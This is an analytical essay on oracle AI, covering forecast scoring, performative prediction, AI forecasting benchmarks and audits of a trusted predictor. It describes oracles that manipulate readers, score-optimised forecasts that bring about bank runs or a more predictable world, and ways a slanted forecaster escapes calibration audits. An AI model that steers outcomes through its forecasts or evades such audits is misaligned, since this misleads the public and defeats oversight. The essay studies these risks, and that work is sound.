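# Oracle AI and control of prediction: could a single trusted predictor be monopolised or used to indoctrinate?

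## What an oracle AI is and how it might be misused

An oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or authority to carry out a plan, so people decide what to do with its answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. Writers on AI risk have mostly treated oracles as a safety measure, because a very capable AI might be dangerous if it could do more than answer questions.

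A system like that could still be dangerous because of who owns it. Suppose a single oracle predicted elections, recessions, wars and epidemics far better than anything else, and people came to rely on it. Its controller would be the person, company or state that chooses its questions, directs its training and decides which answers to release. The controller could try to drive out rival predictors, including other AI systems, forecasting crowds, statistical offices and prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on events, so that prices work as probabilities). It could also slant the answers to shape what a whole society expects and believes. It isn't obvious that anyone could do this, because several things would have to be true at once.

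### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into four types. As Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an oracle only answers questions, while a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, perhaps in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool, unlike the other three, has no goals. One reader of the summary compared the oracle to a search engine, the genie to an industrial robot, and the sovereign to an automated trading system.

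The types overlap. An oracle may be a tool, or it may be a goal-directed agent that its builders have confined to answering questions. Each type can also more or less imitate the others. For example, people could ask an oracle for a blueprint and build the thing themselves, getting what a genie would have made on command. The types differ more in how much control people keep. Unlike a sovereign, an oracle always needs an operator, which makes it look safe but also means that much depends on the operator. Partly for this reason, Bostrom ranks the types by safety only hesitantly. On Grace's reading, the order becomes less clear once one counts dependence on a single human.

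Narrow oracles with superhuman ability already exist, and Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator. People have little reason to fear the political power of calculator manufacturers, because anyone can check a sum on paper or on another maker's machine. But nobody can check a forecast of next year's unemployment until the actual figures are available.

Oracles can receive two sorts of question. Prediction questions have the form "what would happen if", such as "What would happen to unemployment if the central bank raised interest rates by a point?" Problem questions have the form "how can we achieve", such as "How could we halve unemployment?" An oracle answers a prediction question with a number or a probability, which later events may support. It answers a problem question with a plan, which can contain steps whose purpose the reader doesn't see. A related taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser,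 described on LessWrong, distinguishes a "predictor", which turns a body of data into probabilities for future data, from an "advisor", which answers what we ought to do.

Most of what follows concerns prediction questions, because millions of people can see and act on a public forecast. But a patient user can also use a predictor as an advisor, by asking what would happen under each of a thousand policies and picking the one with the best forecast. So it matters a good deal who can ask questions and how often.

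### Scoring a forecast

An oracle that is honest about an uncertain future will mostly answer in probabilities, and a single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. If the oracle gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound, so people can judge the oracle's skill only over many forecasts.

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for any other probability it uses. Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten. Forecaster A gives a 70% chance of rain every morning. Forecaster B gives a 100% chance on five of the days, all of which turn out wet, and 40% on the other five, two of which turn out wet. Both are calibrated, but B's forecasts are more useful for planning a picnic.

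The difference shows up in the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each wet day and 0.7² = 0.49 on each dry one, averaging 0.21. B scores 0 on the five certain days, 0.36 on each of the two other wet days and 0.16 on each of the three dry ones, averaging 0.12. Someone who forecast 50% every day would score 0.25.

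Now let A believe 70% but announce 90%, perhaps because A also sells umbrellas. The average goes up to (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, no better than the coin-flipper. The general result is short. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper if the best report is the true probability. Such a rule rewards honesty only if the report doesn't change the outcome and the forecaster cares about the score. For example, a forecaster with enough umbrellas to sell would accept the 0.04 penalty for misreporting the chance of rain.

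### Whose aims?

The older literature on oracles is mainly about the danger from the system itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that an oracle can't be free of goals, because finding true answers among a vast number of false ones is a search with a target. In LessWrong's account of the argument, more computing power would help with that search, so an oracle might conclude that converting everything around it into computers would improve its answers. Such an oracle would have a reason to manipulate the people who read its answers.

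In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined possible safeguards at length and cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than unconfined AI. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, acknowledges in a single clause that owners might use oracles "in selfish or destructive ways", then returns to the risks from the AI itself. Bostrom's book goes a little further. According to Grace, it makes the separate point that people may misuse an oracle even if it works as intended.

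The companion paper also gives a good explanation, though it doesn't draw attention to it, of why the second danger would remain even if the first were solved. It argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe autonomous AI because people with opposed values can agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and neo-Nazis would each give an autonomous AI different goals, but all of them would want an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. As the paper puts it colloquially, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi has no bearing on whether an oracle is safe. This is a real engineering advantage, but it also means that an oracle that is perfectly safe in this sense would serve Hitler as well as Gandhi.

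The first group to own a superintelligent oracle (one far beyond human ability) could use it to find out which competitors were close to building another, what would delay them, which officials would object and what would win those officials over. The group could do this even if the oracle never lied and had no goals of its own. Until a second oracle existed, outsiders could not ask the same questions about the group.

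Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented on Grace's summary, argued that an aggressive narcissist in charge of an obedient oracle would probably become a dictator. He thought this was a reason to prefer machines with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command, even though an oracle seems safe. But such machines could presumably also refuse their controllers for bad reasons.

The danger from an oracle itself partly overlaps with the danger from whoever controls it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off. That dependence would also protect the oracle's owner. The paper also concludes that restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow down an attempt at persuasion but would not stop the oracle from steering people through the content of its answers.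 A human controller could likewise steer people without persuasive language, just by changing a forecast from 40% to 55% on the right question.

### The argument in five premises

The case against leaving a trusted oracle in one controller's hands can now take a form that is open to testing piece by piece.

1. One predictor is clearly better than every other, and most people trust it.
2. Its forecasts move what people do.
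3. The public cannot tell slanted answers from honest ones.
4. The controller can make it the only predictor of its kind, or keep it so.
5. Sustained slanting produces lasting beliefs.

Therefore the controller holds political power that ordinary checks do not reach.

The ordinary checks, such as elections, courts, a free press and competition, depend on people being able to find out when someone is misleading them and turn to someone else. Premise 3 rules out the first, since without it slanting would end in a scandal, and premise 4 rules out the second, since without it suspicious users could leave. Premise 5 separates indoctrination from ordinary influence, because without it the controller's hold lasts only as long as the slanting does.

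The argument concerns an oracle whose answers reach the public. An owner could instead keep the answers private and use them to trade, negotiate or fight. This would also give the owner a large advantage, but it wouldn't depend on anyone else trusting the oracle, and it would need different remedies.

### Is any predictor clearly better yet?

Premise 1 is the easiest of the five to check against present facts, because forecasters are ranked publicly. For most of the past decade, the top of these rankings was held by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

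ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses only questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows, which, as Epoch AI points out, removes the risk that a model has seen the answer in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the others from databases of prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. In October 2025, the superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

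By July 2026 that lead had nearly or entirely gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the firm Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On a one-sided test of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These values mean the data cannot rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show it. Cassi's was also the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute added that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that it used a statistical extrapolation to account for the time since, and that it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

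Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, replied within the month. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it objected that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. That seems right, but the company's other complaint matters more for premise 1. ForecastBench supplies market prices with its market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, extended the check to the whole leaderboard in *The copier line* (2026). Of the 527 forecasters listed as of 11 August, 442 scored worse on market questions than they would have by repeating the price. After a correction for multiple tests, none beat repeating the price, and Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to doing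 so.

An oracle that can't beat the market price is not clearly better than the market. If it gets part of its accuracy from that price, a controller who shut down the markets would also make the oracle less accurate.

Metaculus's contest is cleaner in one respect, because it hides the human forecasts from the bots. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers some of the same live questions as the ten best bots. A score of zero means the bots and the Pros did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series of scores.

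| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap between the Pros and the bots narrowed sharply from mid-2025 to spring 2026. Good Judgment's July statement that the Pros were ahead "by a large margin" relied on the older seasons. The spring figures came out on 2 September, under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in that round. Wilson also found that pooling all 274 bots gave a much worse result (−12.08) than the top ten.

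On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reported that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship. The milestone is limited, because the cup covers about four months and its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written while AI agents already held five of the top ten places, compared such results to exhibition matches. Its author deserves some credit for this caution, since he works with Preseen, one of the competing AI firms.

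AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best people on ordinary short-range questions, but an oracle worth monopolising would have to do well on harder ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), based on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, puts conditional forecasts, which answer "what would happen if" questions, near the top of its list of what remains unproven. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at plain forecasts, and its experts still placed them below top superforecasters.

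Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about cause and effect. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecaster asked, before the 2026 American elections, whether a weak economy the following year is more likely if the Democrats win. The correct answer may be yes, but only because an economy already in trouble would help the Democrats win. A voter wants to know what the victory would cause, and nobody can observe the same election with both results. The institute's researchers have turned to Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and watch what follows. Nobody yet knows how well AI systems predict the effects of such changes in the real world, or how well they forecast many years ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the progress of AI itself year after year.

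In premise 1, the word "one" is further from the truth than the word "better". Cassi, Mantic, Preseen, FutureSearch, Torchcast, xAI and Google DeepMind all have strong systems, and none has a clear lead. Entering the field also takes little time or money. Jeffrey Liang built the cup-winning bot alone in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and he finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But these rivals are not fully independent, because they build on large language models from a handful of companies. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters, so if one predictor ever does take a clear lead, it may well belong to a company that makes the underlying models.

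There is also little sign that the public broadly trusts AI forecasts. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), a founder of Preseen says hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. Mantic has worked for the British government and a large American company. When the public does see these forecasts, it can see several together. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from academic experts and the Metaculus crowd next to those of three AI firms, and includes the firms' reasoning.

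According to the Hindustan Times, a team of superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. People might come to rely on an AI forecaster long before it was clearly the best, simply because it was the one they could afford.

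## Predictions that change what they predict

When people act on a forecast, they sometimes change the event it predicted. When a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. When a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high chance of default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative.

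Premise 2 of the argument is that an oracle's forecasts would change what people do. If so, whoever controls the oracle may be able to bring about some events just by predicting them. But this influence could also make the oracle fail, because a forecast that changes events might easily make itself false.

### Can a public forecast still come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that would invalidate the forecast (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, 2023). If he was right, a trusted oracle would keep getting social questions wrong until people stopped trusting it.

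Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts the same year, showed that a published forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Let q be the published forecast and R(q) the chance of the event once people have reacted. The forecast is accurate if R(q) = q, which makes q a fixed point. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 90% when the forecast is zero, and falls by half a percentage point for every point added to the forecast. A forecast of 60% then produces a 60% chance of a jam.

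At least one fixed point exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The curve for R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

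If the outcome does jump, there may be no fixed point. If every driver stays at home when the forecast chance of a jam reaches 50% and sets out otherwise, a low forecast causes a jam and a high one prevents it, so no forecast is right. Real crowds usually respond more smoothly, because people have different thresholds. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more general problem in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

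Even if a fixed point exists, the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing the whole reaction curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. Economists in the 1950s had little hope of measuring this curve. A company that could watch millions of users respond to its forecasts would have a much better chance, and would also learn what each possible forecast would make people do.

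The LessWrong essay *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes Simon on a more troubling possibility in elections. In his model, there is always a forecast that comes true without changing the winner, but there may also be forecasts that come true and change the winner. If the pollster publishes one of those, the candidate who would have won without any forecast loses, and the pollster appears to have called the election correctly.

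### A bank with two correct forecasts

Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.05 if the oracle publishes a forecast below 0.30. A forecast of 0.30 or higher sends depositors rushing to withdraw their money, which raises the probability of failure to 0.99. The only fixed points, where the published forecast equals the resulting probability, are 0.05 and 0.99.

The expected Brier score of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the forecast that spares the bank and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the one that ruins it. Lower scores are better, so an oracle rewarded only for accuracy would choose to ruin the bank. It would do so because failure is easier to predict than survival in this example, even if it had no hostility to banks.

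A human controller could exploit this even if the oracle had no preferences. Over a hundred such banks, a controller who publishes 5% each time will see about five fail, and one who publishes 99% will see about 99 fail. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A controller who had bet against the banks' shares could therefore ruin the banks by publishing 99%, without ever publishing a false probability, and would get a better Brier score than by publishing 5%. The forecasts would still be slanted, because the controller chose them for private gain, but nobody could find the slant by comparing them with outcomes.

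Even an honest controller has to pick one of the two numbers, and staying silent about one bank while rating all the others might alarm depositors just as much.

The problem doesn't depend on the artificial jump at 0.30. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) models a bank run using a smooth reaction curve with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The lowest and highest tie with an expected Brier score of 0.09. But forecasting a run with certainty gets a better score, 0.054, and the real chance of a run is then 94.6%. An oracle optimised only for its score would therefore make a run very likely and also overstate its probability.

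### Why a wrong forecast can get the best score

The expected Brier score, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), rewards honesty only if the report q has no effect on the true probability p. McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in a 1956 paper, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). If p depends on q, the forecaster can lower the second term by choosing a report that pushes p towards 0 or 1.

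Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the chance of heads is 65% plus a tenth of the published forecast.

| Published forecast of heads | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 72.2% (the fixed point) | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The exaggerated forecast is 2.5 percentage points too high, which adds 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the expected penalty. But it also makes the coin slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected penalty by about 0.0012. Because the added penalty is the square of the exaggeration, halving the exaggeration cuts the increase to a quarter but the reduction only to about half. A small enough exaggeration therefore improves the expected score whenever the forecast has some influence and the event's probability isn't exactly 50%.

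Oesterheld and colleagues proved that changing the scoring rule doesn't generally fix this. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest report scores best when forecasts have no influence), there are cases where a single fixed point exists but a different report scores better, even if the world dampens the forecast's effect. When they drew smooth reaction curves at random, the best report was almost never a fixed point, excluding reports that give some outcome zero probability.

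The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences events. Let α be the number of points by which the true chance moves for each point of forecast. With two outcomes, a straight-line reaction and α below one half, the report with the best Brier score satisfies

q − p = α(q − ½),

unless it runs into 0 or 1. For the coin, α is 0.1 and q is 0.75, which gives the gap of 0.025. If α is 0.01, the gap is never more than half a percentage point, but as α approaches 0.5 it can reach almost 25 points. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the reported and true probabilities. That shows that large errors are possible, but random reactions tell us little about how strongly real people respond.

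For questions with two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as one likes, but accuracy then matters far more at some probabilities than at others. A model trained this way might forecast badly where the rule gives accuracy little weight. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also allows audits and constructs a class of rules that discourages manipulation in his model.

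Another approach trains the oracle as if the probabilities were already settled when it answers, so it isn't rewarded for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to fixed points, and that accidents such as the initial forecast determine which one. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.20 would settle at 0.05, while a first forecast of 0.40 would settle at 0.99. This approach removes the oracle's incentive to favour the bank run, but the controller can still choose the initial forecast.

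### The pull towards a predictable world

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a short story about a forecasting machine that its makers designed only to be accurate. One character worries that its answers about the stock market will come true because people trade on them. Another passage suggests that the machine might bring about Orwell's boot stamping on a human face forever because it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error", rather than out of spite.

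The story depends on the term p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. An influential oracle that minimised this term across thousands of questions would favour a world with few surprises. For example, it would score better in a country where the same party always wins than in one with close elections.

An oracle would learn to steer outcomes through its predictions only if its training rewarded it for the effects of its own answers. A model trained only on past questions gets no such reward, because its answers can't change those outcomes. But the company that runs the model can have the same incentive, since its reputation improves whenever its forecasts do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a company can predict better either by learning more about the world as it is or by steering the world towards something easier to predict.

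A company might also end up with self-confirming forecasts without planning to. Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on the latest data, which already reflects how people reacted to the previous version. If those reactions are weak enough and certain other conditions hold, the process settles on a model that further retraining doesn't change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this outcome to an echo chamber, because the data collected under that model never contradicts it, even though a different model might have done better.

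Prediction markets can have the opposite problem, because they can reward traders for causing surprises. A trader who can cause an unlikely event can bet on it at long odds and then make it happen. *Real-Life Examples* gives this as a reason for rules against insider trading. Without them, a chief executive could profit by betting against the company and then ruining it.

### How much have forecasts moved events?

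The clearest case happened by accident on the night of the 2018 American midterm elections, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and its live model briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports that the odds on the betting market PredictIt then moved above 50% for the Republicans, and yields on American government bonds jumped by two to four basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Financial experts thought the forecast was responsible because little else was happening at the time, though traders could in principle have misread the same early results themselves.

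Someone may also have moved a market on purpose. *Real-Life Examples* quotes FiveThirtyEight's reporting on Delphi Analytica, an unknown polling outfit whose website was barely a week old when it supposedly began surveying Michigan voters. Its poll had the musician Kid Rock beating Senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet that would pay a dollar if Stabenow won fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70. Kid Rock, who had shared the poll, later said he would take a "hard look" at running. The poll was probably fake, and nobody had particular reason to trust it.

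In 2014 a widely noticed forecast put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015. The actual number was far lower, and according to the same essay, the forecast helped trigger the international response that kept it down. The forecast assumed no further intervention, so the lower number didn't refute it. It is also hard to say how much of the response would have happened without the forecast.

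The best-known financial example is the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) notes that the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo found that the model "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. The market came to resemble the model, which is a larger effect than a brief change in one price. Belief in the model was not the only cause, however, since traders could use it to profit from prices that deviated from it.

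### Election forecasts and turnout

Westwood and colleagues also ran two experiments on election forecasts. In the first, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read about an invented Senate race. Some saw the expected vote share of the candidate they agreed with, some saw the probability that this candidate would win, and some saw both. The formats conveyed essentially the same information, since a 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. But people who saw "87%" expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, while people who saw "55%" expected 56.5%. About 9% of those who saw only a probability seem to have mistaken it for a vote share. A controller could evidently make a race look like a landslide by changing only how the forecast is expressed.

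The second experiment was a game with 1,171 people recruited online. The researchers gave each player $15 and assigned them to a team for each of five mock elections. A vote cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. When the forecast was 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points, it fell by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect, though these shares ranged only from 40% to 60%.

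It's unclear how far this carries over to real elections, where people also vote out of duty or habit. In the first experiment, around 93% of respondents said they would vote in every condition. In survey data from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but this is only a correlation. The largest estimate that Westwood and colleagues cite comes from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Exit polls nearly reveal the result, so an ordinary forecast presumably has a smaller effect. In experiments, mailing people postcards about how close a race was had no detectable effect on turnout, although nobody knows how many recipients read them.

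Lower turnout also doesn't necessarily change who wins. In the game, the researchers found no sign that the forecast affected the team ahead differently from the team behind, and equal losses on both sides don't change the result. The effect would matter if one side paid more attention to forecasts, as Westwood and colleagues suspect Democrats did in 2016. In a tied race with 60% turnout on each side, a 3.4-point drop in one side's turnout would make that side lose by about 2.9 points. Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points. The researchers said in their *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast* that they could not definitively say whether forecasts were decisive that year.

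### Which questions can a forecast influence?

One objection to premise 2 is that forecasts barely affect most of the things people want to know about. Tomorrow's rain, for example, doesn't depend on whether anyone carries an umbrella. This is true, and performativity gives the controller no power on such questions. A slanted rain forecast can still change what people do, but it is wrong, and enough such forecasts will noticeably worsen the predictor's Brier score.

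On other questions, a higher forecast leads to a lower outcome. Palacio-Vera gives the example of traffic jams, and calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits". Epidemics can work in a similar way, because a frightening forecast makes people take precautions. The reaction curve then slopes downwards and can meet the diagonal only once, so the controller has at most one forecast that will come true. A controller could still exaggerate an epidemic to keep people at home, but cases would then come in below the forecast, which would look much the same as a successful warning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the purpose of predicting an illness is often to prevent it, so a health agency may be doing its job well when its forecasts fail.

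Questions about bank runs are the most dangerous kind. Depositors are what Palacio-Vera calls "trackers", people who do what they expect others to do. Currency crises and panic buying work in much the same way. He finds that when everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even if no correct private one does, because the announcement itself settles what happens.

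Still, the controller can choose between several correct forecasts only if people react very strongly to the forecast. Over some range, each percentage point added to the forecast has to raise the chance of the event by more than one point. Such a strong reaction is unlikely if depositors see a dozen forecasts that disagree, or if deposit insurance gives them little reason to run. It is more plausible if they all look at the same oracle and know that everyone else does too. The power premise 2 gives the controller therefore depends heavily on the trust in premise 1 and the monopoly in premise 4.

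Elections are somewhere in between. Some voters move towards the leader and others towards the underdog. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about the strength of each effect. Forecasts probably move few votes, but a few can decide a close election. Forecasts can also influence people with much more power than a voter. James Comey, then director of the FBI, wrote to Congress shortly before the 2016 election that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that he had assumed she would win, and that this was a factor in his decision to send the letter.

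The objection is right about most questions, but a controller wouldn't need to influence most of them. An oracle could give honest forecasts of rain, harvests and delivery times for years, and people who came to trust those forecasts would probably also believe its forecast about a bank.

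## What a track record can and cannot prove

People would have some basis for trusting the oracle, since anyone who kept its forecasts of rain or harvests could count how many came true. Premise 3 of the argument, that the public cannot tell slanted answers from honest ones, looks doubtful for a predictor with thousands of forecasts behind it. Suppose, though, that people have no second predictor to compare it with and must judge the oracle only by its answers and what happened afterwards.

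### Checking answers at random

Suppose the oracle has given a million answers, each plainly right or wrong, and auditors check a random sample of 1,000 and find no errors. If a fraction r of the answers were wrong, the chance of drawing 1,000 correct ones would be about (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 0.003, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

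The auditors don't need to know how the oracle works or what its controller wants, and the audit would work just as well for a billion answers as for a million. A controller who falsified 1% of the answers would have about one chance in 23,000 of passing.

But 0.3% of a million answers is 3,000 answers, and a controller who wanted to ruin a bank or tip an election might need to falsify only ten. A random sample of a thousand answers would have about a 1% chance of including any of those ten. Random audits therefore protect people much better from routine falsification than from a rare lie on a question that matters.

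The calculation also assumes that the checked answers are a fair sample and that auditors can tell whether each one is right. But most forecasts are probabilities, which auditors can't mark right or wrong one at a time, and the forecasts they can check this year are not a fair sample of all the forecasts an oracle makes.

### How many forecasts it takes to find a small slant

Suppose the oracle's honest forecast on some questions is 50%, but its controller publishes 55% instead. An auditor collects the 55% forecasts and calculates what share of the events happened. That share should be about 55% if the forecasts are honest and about 50% if they are slanted.

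Chance blurs the difference. With n independent questions, the observed frequency has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about √(0.25/n), where 0.25 is the variance of one yes-or-no outcome near 50%. In a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor raises the alarm if the frequency is more than 1.96 standard errors away from 55%. To have an 80% chance of catching a real slant, the auditor needs the five-point gap to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. So

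0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.25/n), which gives n = 2.80² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784.

With 784 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and the auditor flags a slant when the gap reaches 3.5 points. Halving the slant quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it.

| Size of the slant | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 |
| 5 points | 784 |
| 2 points | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 19,600 |

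An auditor who knew in advance which way the controller would lean could use a one-sided test and find a five-point slant with about 618 questions. But if the controller slants only one in ten of the 55% forecasts, the average gap falls to half a point and the auditor needs 78,400 questions. The auditor needs even more if the questions aren't independent, as when one national swing decides thirty races at once.

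Resolved questions on important subjects are scarce. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting system on ForecastBench questions released over eight weeks, of which 243 came from prediction markets. If the forecasts on those 243 questions had all been near 50% and five points too high, an auditor would have had only about a one-in-three chance of noticing. The test also included 1,344 questions from databases, which would be enough to detect a five-point slant, but only if the controller had slanted those forecasts too.

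Brier scores don't make the slant much easier to detect, because a five-point slant adds only 0.0025 (0.05²) to the expected score. The superforecasters' lead of 0.020 over GPT-4.5 was eight times as large. An oracle with that lead could exaggerate every forecast by ten points and still rank first.

A careful controller can also slant forecasts while keeping them perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose it publishes 55% for some banks whose honest probability of failure is 50%, and 55% for an equal number of football matches whose honest probability of a home win is 60%. Events with a 55% forecast will then happen about 55% of the time, however many of them the auditor counts. The auditor could find the slant by looking at the banks separately, but that would take hundreds of resolved bank forecasts.

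### Honest wherever anyone can check

Simpler still, the controller could leave short-range forecasts alone and distort only long-range ones. Nobody can check a forecast for 2046 until 2046, by which time the controller may have sold the company or left office. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that long-term questions are very important for decisions, but that it isn't feasible to wait for the answers before evaluating the forecaster.

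Conditional forecasts give the controller even more room to mislead without being caught. Suppose a government asks how likely each of two contractors is to finish a bridge on time. The oracle forecasts 60% for the first and 70% for the second, but the controller owns shares in the first, so it publishes 60% for the first and 50% for the second. The government hires the first contractor, and over many such contracts about 60% of the bridges open on time, matching the published forecast. Nobody can score the false forecast, because it kept the second contractor from being hired to build the bridge.

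Some questions have no observable answer, such as how many people would have died in an epidemic without a lockdown. Even a long, honest record may be a poor guide to a predictor's accuracy on a new kind of question. Paleka and colleagues give the example of pandemics before 2020, for which there were no suitable past results to test forecasters on.

Auditors could include such questions by sampling from everything the oracle answers, but they would have to wait decades for some outcomes and would never learn others. If they dropped those questions, the sample would no longer be fair, and the 0.3% bound would apply only to the answers they could check. Auditors can hide which factual answers they intend to verify, but the controller can usually tell which forecasts they will check from the wording and the date.

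A predictor's success on short-range questions is some evidence that it can answer longer-range ones, because both require good data and sound reasoning. But the controller's honesty about next month's rainfall is weak evidence that it will be honest about next decade's wars, since it has more to gain from lying about the wars and is less likely to fear being caught.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

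The controller in these examples has good forecasts and conceals some of them. Economic theorists have studied how a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass a test designed to identify experts.

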